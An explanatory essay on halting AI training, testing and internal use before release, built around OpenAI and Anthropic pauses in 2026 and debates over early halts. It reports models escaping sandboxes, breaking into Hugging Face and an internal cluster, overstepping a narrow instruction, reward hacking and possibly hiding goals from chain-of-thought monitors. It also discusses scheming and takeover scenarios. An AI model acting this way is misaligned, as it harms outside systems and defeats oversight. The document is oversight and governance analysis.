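# Halting AI training runs and internal use before a model is released

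## What can be stopped before an AI model is released?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it spends months training the model, testing it and, increasingly, using it in its own work. The company can halt any of these activities. A halt is a deliberate stop to a model's training, testing or use, and a pause is a halt that the company intends to be temporary. Laws and company policies increasingly call for developers, the companies that train and control models, to be able to stop advanced AI. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, carried out several such halts on models that the public had never used.

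These models are neural networks, which are layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains. The weights together make up the model and are stored in files, so anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run it. Running a trained model to produce text, code or actions is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which it can later resume. All this takes large numbers of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can build frontier models, which are among the most capable in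 existence at the time.

### One model from pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic introduced in April 2026, went through the usual stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long public account of how the company tested the model, gives dates and incidents for several of those stages.

Work began with pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. For this model, the data was a mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and material that other models had produced. Pretraining runs as one very large program, spread over thousands of chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents. Nobody uses the model yet, though engineers watch the measurements and try out saved copies. Some rules apply only when the amount of training computation exceeds a compute threshold, which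 is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps).

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. To let the model practise tasks such as fixing software, the developer gives it tools and a sandbox, an isolated machine with restricted network access. RL involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt tasks before each update to its weights. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour during training and found that the model occasionally got round the network restrictions, reached the open internet and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut through the task. It tried to do so in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about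 0.01% of episodes.

Evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and tends to do, can happen at different stages of development. Anthropic tested snapshots of Mythos Preview from various points in training, as well as a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Such tests often involve two separate sets of machines, one that runs the model and one that serves as a sandbox for it to act in. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of its sandbox and message the researcher in charge, who learned from an email that it had succeeded. Anthropic stressed that the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and that the model showed no ability to reach those weights.

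Outside testers, including government organisations, also had access to Mythos Preview before release. A developer can later cut off testers who use a model through an interface, but not those who have downloaded it. In *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), the UK government also warned that letting evaluators download a model onto their own hardware raises the chance of a theft or leak, and suggested giving access through an interface unless security is adequate.

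Then the developer's own staff start to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. The model still runs on machines the developer controls, but it may now work on the company's code and interact with its internal systems. Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model while specialists ran roughly a dozen sets of checks. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

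Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, beyond invited testers. Anthropic released Mythos Preview six weeks later, on 7 April, but only to a limited number of partners who maintain important software and agreed to use the model for cybersecurity. In June it released a later model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Customers using either form send requests to the model but never receive its weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and after that nobody can recall them.

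### What a model may already be doing

Training and internal use overlap. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally in February and continued to train it. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and adjusted the training at several points in response. When a researcher asked one early version to end a single evaluation, it ended every similar evaluation on the server, for all users. The 24-hour check missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

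A model can also help to build itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says the company's engineers used early versions of the coding model to debug its training, diagnose test results and manage its deployment. Halting such a model takes a tool away from the people developing it.

A model can therefore be in use before its release, and some models are never released. Stix and colleagues think developers will probably use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that one of these models was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

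### Five kinds of halt

Since so much can be going on at once, "stopping the model" can refer to at least five different acts.

| Halt | What stops | What carries on | What remains on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting a planned run | Training that has yet to begin | Other runs and all use of existing models | Data, code and any model from which the run would have started |
| Pausing a run | Changes to the weights and, in RL, the model's attempts at tasks | Other runs; use of snapshots from before the pause | The latest checkpoint and any earlier ones the developer kept |
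| Freezing checkpoints | Resuming or running the model from those files | Work with any copy outside the freeze | The files, behind encryption or access limits |
| Stopping evaluations and other inference in research clusters | Tests, experiments and RL that need the model to act | Pretraining; service to staff and customers from other machines | All weights and checkpoints |
| Withdrawing a model from staff | Employees' use of the model in their work | Training and testing of the same model | All weights and checkpoints |

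By August 2026 OpenAI had used all five, and its statements show how easily they can be confused. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations, which suggests the run had not begun. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that it had "restarted" the run, which suggests the run had begun before the hold. The difference matters because only a run that has begun adds a partly trained model to what the developer has stored. The developer can resume training that model, and a thief can steal it.

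OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for deployment. Saying simply that the company "paused training" would suggest a wider halt. Pausing one run doesn't necessarily stop pretraining elsewhere in the company or prevent staff from using a snapshot from the week before.

Freezing a model goes further than pausing it because it also blocks access to the saved files. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype, encrypted it and restricted research access to it. A frozen model does nothing, but it still exists, and the UK government said in 2023 that merely possessing some models may be dangerous if the developer cannot keep others from obtaining the weights. A freeze also covers only the copies the developer knows about, and a missed checkpoint from slightly earlier in the same run may be almost as capable.

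Halting inference can also halt part of training. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier model inference in its research clusters, the groups of machines on which it runs experiments, for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. RL with tools consists largely of such inference, so it stops too. Pretraining can continue because it does not require the model to act. OpenAI restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. In mid-August, a significant number of those involving Astra, the model it was then preparing for release, were still on hold.

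Withdrawing a model ends its internal deployment without deleting its weights. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods that got round its sandbox and posted results to a public code repository, against its instructions. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal deployment. It then trained the model further, put it back in situations where it had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place, and eventually restored limited access for staff. A developer can therefore withdraw a model and keep training it, or pause training while staff continue to use the model.

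### Ability, duty and decision

To carry out any of these halts, a developer has to know which runs are using the model and where the copies are, and be able to reach someone with the authority to stop them. Even a large company may not meet these conditions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered all the training and inference in which models used tools. Under its new arrangements, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

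That expectation is a small, internal duty. Such a rule is called a stop requirement, meaning a provision in law or company policy that requires a developer to be able to halt a model, or to halt it under stated conditions. A provision can require one without the other. In a non-binding list of practices from 2023, the UK government suggested that developers prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to models, which concerns ability. It also suggested that they commit in advance to take certain steps only with specific safeguards in place, which creates a duty.

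A company can also repeal its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. The rollback did not change Anthropic's ability to pause a run.

A developer may decide to halt when no rule requires it, or carry on when one does. No one has reported a government order behind OpenAI's delay of Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. Anthropic stated that its decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. When a developer is able to halt but has no duty to, the decision depends on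 the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time. A law could also impose a duty that no developer could carry out, such as recalling weights it had already published.

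## Why might a halt before release work better than one after it?

Stopping a model is easier when few people have it and nobody is paying for it. That is the core of the case for halting early, and it rests on four premises about a model that its developer has not yet released:

1. One developer holds every copy of the model.
2. No outside customer depends on it.
3. The developer can save the model's state and resume from it later, so it can undo the halt.
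4. Only a few people have to agree to the halt.

If all four conditions hold, the developer can stop the model everywhere at once without disrupting anyone else's business, and can reverse the decision a month later.

Which premise fails first after release depends on the kind of release. If the developer publishes the weights, it no longer has the only copies once someone downloads them. If customers instead use the model through an interface, the developer still has every copy and can switch the model off. In that case, the first premise to fail is that the model has no customers. People build products and working habits around the model, lose something when it disappears, and will want a say in any halt.

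| Premise | Before release | Release through an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer holds every copy | Holds, barring theft | Holds, barring theft | Fails at the first download |
| No outside customer depends on the model | Holds | Fails first, as customers build on the model | Fails as people adopt the model |
| The developer can undo the halt | Holds | Holds for the model, but customers may not return | There is no complete halt to undo |
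| Few people have to agree | Holds | Weakens, because customers and partners may object | Fails, because each holder decides alone |

### Where the argument comes from

The most detailed support for the premise about copies comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed 35 measures that governments could use to restrict AI and graded how ready the technology for each one is. They saw no technological hurdle to restricting chips inside data centres, for instance with kill switches, but judged that not even working prototypes exist for restricting consumer computers. They call these grades preliminary. In discussing emergencies, they say that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward while it runs only in data centres, but they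 aren't sure that anyone could shut it down once it has spread to personal computers. Their ideas for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses.

This supports a slightly different conclusion from the one the argument needs. Barnett and colleagues are concerned with where the copies are, and a released model that customers reach through an interface may still sit in a few data centres. They also have in mind a much larger halt than one company's pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that could last decades. Many governments would have to agree to that, so the premise that few people must agree would not hold.

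METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, contrasts this with cars, for which crash tests make sense because the main risk is to the people who use them. Someone may steal an AI model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. In METR's view, testing just before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms. It therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It still regards testing before release as necessary, because that can prevent harm by outside users.

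Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, look more closely at internal use. A model that staff use may lack the safeguards the public version will have, and may have access to the company's chips and perhaps to the systems that train its successor. They admit there is little public evidence of what companies actually allow. Their main fear is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They think scheming would be most dangerous in a model that helps build other models.

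If each model helps to build the next, a company may already be using a stronger model by the time it releases the first, and halting the released model would leave its successor running. A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Stix and colleagues take algorithms to be improving about threefold a year, meaning that a year later a developer needs only a third of the computation to reach the same performance. If a model working inside the company raised this to ninefold, a year of progress at the old rate would take six months, since the square root of nine is three. The ninefold figure is an assumption, but OpenAI did have GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Rather than wait for release, Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use and deciding in advance which results will trigger restrictions, the most extreme of which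 would be not deploying the model internally at all.

### How well the premises hold

Theft is the most obvious way for a developer to lose control of the copies. METR points out in a footnote that the weights can still be stolen after training stops. By contrast, the risks from internal use end when staff stop using the model, and the risks from outside users end when the developer takes it off the public interface. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than either kind of use.

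To be able to undo a halt, the developer has to keep the files needed to resume, and those are the files a thief would want. A halt that is easy to undo is therefore incomplete, because someone could still steal the model. Good security reduces this risk, but Barnett and colleagues think securing model weights in practice will still take significant effort.

A halt can miss modified copies of a model as well as checkpoints. Stix and colleagues note that some companies seem to let staff fine-tune base models, which means training them a little further for a particular purpose. The resulting variants are hard to track.

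Even a developer with perfect control of every copy of a model cannot undo what the model has already done. Halting the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could prevent further damage, but reverting them to an earlier checkpoint would not reverse the breach.

The premise about customers is sounder, although staff may come to depend on a model too. But customers and outside researchers also notice problems once a model is released. Stix and colleagues point out that anyone can track the abilities of released systems by using them, while a company's internal models could improve greatly without outsiders knowing. If the gains came from better software, there might not even be a new data centre to alert outsiders. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to have weaker incentives to make a model safe for staff than for customers, whose complaints can damage a company's reputation.

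Because only a few people have to agree to a halt before release, it can be quick, but only if those people want one. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually uses it to gain power. In that case, the only people able to order a halt are the ones it should restrain. The people in charge may also have commercial reasons to carry on. Outsiders can't ask a developer to stop training or internal use they don't know about, and the law doesn't always require the developer to tell them.

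METR recommends that developers publish their policies, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers, though it concedes that secrecy gives some protection against theft. Stix and colleagues propose setting up an oversight board, possibly including government officials, and sharing information with selected agencies. Either approach would probably make halts slower or more contentious. That seems acceptable, because the ability to halt quickly is of little use if the people who have it will never use it.

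### Why not control how people use AI instead?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that regulators are right to focus more on the use of AI than on its development. They say that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In a phishing attack, for example, someone might use AI to search social media, choose a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider email filters, browser protections and staff training better defences than limits on the model. For biological weapons, they favour controls on the purchase of materials and screening of orders.

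Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are hard to establish before deployment, which is a problem for early halts. A developer with a half-trained model has to guess at harms that depend on customers it doesn't yet have. Halting is therefore easiest at the stage when there is the least evidence for it, and a halt on weak evidence may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Google, for example, has built language models into software that searches for security flaws.

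The same writers argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to get around. Adversaries can match the leading models within months, and open-weight models are also only months behind, so restricting access delays adversaries by a few months at most. If restricting access is the main defence, a single technical breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. The writers would rather spread defences across society, for instance by helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their own weaknesses.

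Theft, misuse by staff and unintended behaviour, which are METR's examples, can all happen before a model has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this concern by arguing that stronger defences at the target also help against a misaligned AI. Such defences can help protect a power grid, but they don't cover a model that sabotages research inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account also relies on halts. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and they expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it immediately. With an internal model, only the developer can do that.

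Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify who orders the halt. Kapoor and Narayanan object most to government measures that act on anticipated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass normal lawmaking. These objections don't apply to a developer that pauses its own run because the model has escaped its sandbox, but they might all apply to a government that stops a run by emergency decree based on a forecast.

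They also accept that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. Whether a few months is enough depends on the purpose of the halt. A developer that wants to repair its model only needs enough time for the repair, whatever its rivals do, but one that wants to keep a dangerous ability from becoming available needs its rivals to stop too.

Someone who believes that AI is an exceptional technology may still see reasons not to slow it down. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not make AI an ordinary technology. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down could let adversaries overtake the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their proposals, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and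 they ask policymakers to be ready to change course.

### What release teaches, and who gains from delay

OpenAI has argued that release itself improves safety. In a comment to an American government agency on open model weights, OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, since it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that releasing steadily stronger models gives society time to adapt, and that lessons from each can make the next one safer. A long halt before release would delay those lessons.

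OpenAI now describes its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and Brundage argues that this was already the gradual approach the company now recommends.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that wanting a gradual transition is not a reason to develop AI at full speed. If society needs time with each model, pausing work on the next one provides it. The value of learning from release is therefore a reason not to keep a finished model secret, but it may also be a reason to halt a training run. OpenAI also accepts that a model's risks could one day outweigh its benefits, and that it might then test the model in controlled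 settings or restrict it to trusted users.

A stronger objection is that delaying release can concentrate power. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed decentralised power among the benefits of wide access. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the AI Futures notes blog, describes how a delay can have the opposite effect. If a company delays release but keeps using each new model to build a stronger one, its own models pull further ahead of everyone else's. The public and most of the government don't see what is coming, and either the company or a misaligned AI inside it ends up in a very strong position.

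The post argues that it is probably too late to intervene once a model capable of taking over is awaiting release. The model might fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the post uses as an illustration, a model fully automates AI research in late 2027. By December the company's leaders are deferring to its misaligned successor, but people do not die out until 2030.

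The post cites recent cases in which a delay applied to the public but not to the developer. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for four months without releasing it. American export controls delayed the release of Claude Fable and may also have delayed its internal use, but did not delay development. The author recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the author would even prefer public release to come before internal use.

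The author is far from confident, and releasing a model also has drawbacks. Rivals can use it in their own research, which could speed up AI development generally, and delaying release probably does reduce misuse in the short term. But the objection applies only when a company keeps using and improving the model it withholds. Pausing training stops the gap from widening, and withdrawing the model from staff narrows it.

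### When the argument goes through

A halt before release can work as intended if the developer knows where all the copies of the model are, can protect them from theft, and acts before the model affects anything outside the company. These conditions are easiest to meet during pretraining and become harder to meet once the model gets tools during reinforcement learning. If the weights leak, a halt still ends the developer's own use of the model, but it can't stop others from using it.

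The case for halting before release is strongest when the danger comes from the model itself, from theft or from people inside the company. When the danger comes from ordinary users, defences elsewhere will often work better, and the developer may need some form of release to understand the problem. The halt must cover training or internal use, because delaying only the release can leave the company further ahead and less open to scrutiny. Someone with the authority to stop the work has to learn of the danger and be willing to act, which probably requires people outside the company to know something about its unreleased models. If the aim is to prevent anyone from having an ability, other developers close to developing it have to halt too.

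## What happened when developers halted training in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on unreleased models during 2026. Most of these halts followed an incident in which a model got into computer systems it was supposed to leave alone, and the companies usually restarted most of the work within weeks. The table lists the main cases and leaves out smaller steps, such as OpenAI's earlier decision to pause staff access to a model built for long tasks.

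| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What carried on | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 19 July | Models under test broke into Hugging Face | The tests, then research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Products for customers | Some work returned quickly; some was still waiting in late August | Each piece of work had to meet new security rules |
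| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking skills | RL on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on other models | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | Further safeguards, and no internet access during training |
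| Anthropic, July and August | Claude models got into real systems during outside tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models; RL in higher-risk environments | RL in other environments | Several weeks; some RL environments were still on hold on 31 August | New monitoring and isolation, with manual review in some cases |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | The start of pretraining for its next model | Work on existing models, including new releases | At least six weeks | The company's own satisfaction with its progress |

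### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, similar in scale to the company's GPT‑5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face during hacking tests in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had chances to stop the models sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) use the internet against the rules and post messages on a message board for other agents that were supposed to be working alone. But the people who dealt with the next problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

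On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service and took it down. The security team closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service by 8 July. OpenAI then restarted the hacking tests, and by the end of that day agents had regained internet access and were leaving each other messages again. The interruption achieved very little because OpenAI had repaired the service without working out what the models were doing with it.

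The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the test runs that day, about eight weeks after the first warning signs. The agents had also turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A model with that access might be able to interfere with a halt, although OpenAI does not report that any tried.

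OpenAI thinks better monitoring would have caught the problem earlier. Its automated monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts), did not cover the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Fortune (2026) also cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was aware of this and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals.

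The halt soon spread beyond the tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training on 20 July, then brought it back with many more restrictions. Computation for RL fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Customers saw no interruption to OpenAI's products.

### The August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause. The announcement gave no dates and described the pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only after it had ended. Based on figures OpenAI released later, the pause seems to have fallen between 20 July and 6 August. In that period, most of the computing power for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested new safeguards, so even the models covered by the pause may have gone through some training.

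OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and, separately, because of preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

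From 7 August, staff could run Astra only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. From these percentages, we can infer that the other models started the week with about three times as many chips as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

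OpenAI's explanation is that researchers found other uses for the chips. The restriction held back work on Astra, as intended, but it did not slow the company's research as a whole.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It first wanted more evidence of alignment (that a model behaves as its developer intends), but it did not say in the announcement how much evidence would be enough.

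### The September pause

About three weeks later, another model got out of its training environment, which was supposed to be offline, and reached an outside chatbot over the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes AI training, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it had contained the incident.

News reports disagree about when OpenAI paused training. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives the date as 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's October post as saying that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which means it began on 20 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* also gives 20 September, so 2 September may be a typo.

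The cause was also unclear at first. The public heard about the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on American government websites over the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* therefore linked the pause to those incidents. In October, OpenAI gave the escape as the reason. It may have stopped the affected run on 20 September and the rest of the work a few days later, in which case the wider halt was shorter than 11 days.

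This pause was broader than the one in August. It covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference for OpenAI's most capable models, whereas the earlier one covered RL on models meant for deployment. It's less clear whether pretraining stopped too, because OpenAI's statement about resuming mentions only RL and internal inference.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments to find weak points. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had cut many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for uses such as logging and checking identities. The agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services, so the isolation in place when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August was weaker than the company had thought. But OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their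 activity from its monitors.

OpenAI had promised not to resume training until it was confident it had additional safeguards. When it resumed, it kept the models offline and gave them stored copies of web pages to practise on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, notes that Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced this change. OpenAI will allow wider access once its safeguards justify it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like. OpenAI also expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

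### Anthropic's summer halts

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told that it was offline. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

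Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company responded by pausing outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Reuters reports that the pause in outside testing lasted several weeks. While its own tests were paused, Anthropic built a monitor that can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. It also searched records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, although models had exploited several mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up.

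Anthropic also paused RL in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules a model practises with. By the end of August most RL had resumed with a similar monitor, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready. Outside testers could resume once they agreed to new rules. For example, by default they must keep the test environment off the internet, check this before each evaluation, and tell the model exactly which targets are in scope.

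Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a temporary pause in advanced training. Anthropic had also intervened in training earlier that year, without any outside incident to prompt it. In February it saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments.

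In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month because its staff were creating new ones faster than they could check them. Anthropic doesn't say that training stopped. More than 10% of the environments had problems, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and Anthropic removed the faulty ones until it had fixed them.

Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse behaviour. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment supports the view that a developer can reduce the risk by stopping early to fix its training. It can't show how much the April freeze achieved, and the incidents reported in July happened despite the freeze.

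### Anthropic's delay to its next model

In November Anthropic delayed a training run instead of halting one already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on the company's proposals for slowing AI development and the steps it had already taken, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. According to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Because the run had not begun, nobody could steal a partly trained model while that work went on.

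Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was using the pause to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that would better protect model weights. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended general release of new ones. Other work continued, and the company had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

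Alongside the delay, Anthropic introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Work on safety and security is exempt. The waiting period is a small version of the remedy for a widening gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

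Amodei calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also considers six weeks a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What the halts have in common

Neither company reported much difficulty stopping its models once it had decided to. OpenAI began shutting down the July tests on the day of the alert. This supports the claim that a developer can halt quickly before release, but noticing that something was wrong took longer. Both companies had monitored training and staff use more closely than their tests. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only afterwards.

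The summer halts at both companies came only after models had entered other organisations' systems. In September OpenAI reacted after a smaller escape. Anthropic's rollback in February and its delay in November show that developers can also act before anyone outside is harmed. This is probably easier when the developer loses only three days of training, or has not yet begun the run, than when a large run is well under way.

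There is much less evidence about a complete halt, because nobody attempted one. Each company stopped the activities it considered most dangerous and, for good reasons, continued others. OpenAI, for instance, prioritized moving safety research into its more secure environments. But we can't tell from these cases whether a developer could stop all training and internal use for a month, or what would go wrong if it tried.

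The pauses were also voluntary, in that neither company has said a law or official order required them. Each company chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to restart, though politicians and experts were pressing developers to slow down. OpenAI's experience suggests that the decision to restart deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to stop. In July it resumed without understanding what its models were doing, and in August with flaws in how it isolated them that it found only after another escape.

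Outsiders could check parts of this account. METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what had happened. But investigating a break-in does not confirm that a training run has stopped, or that the fixes made during a pause work. In October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

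Late disclosure made checking even harder. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks the public had no way of knowing that the pause was over.

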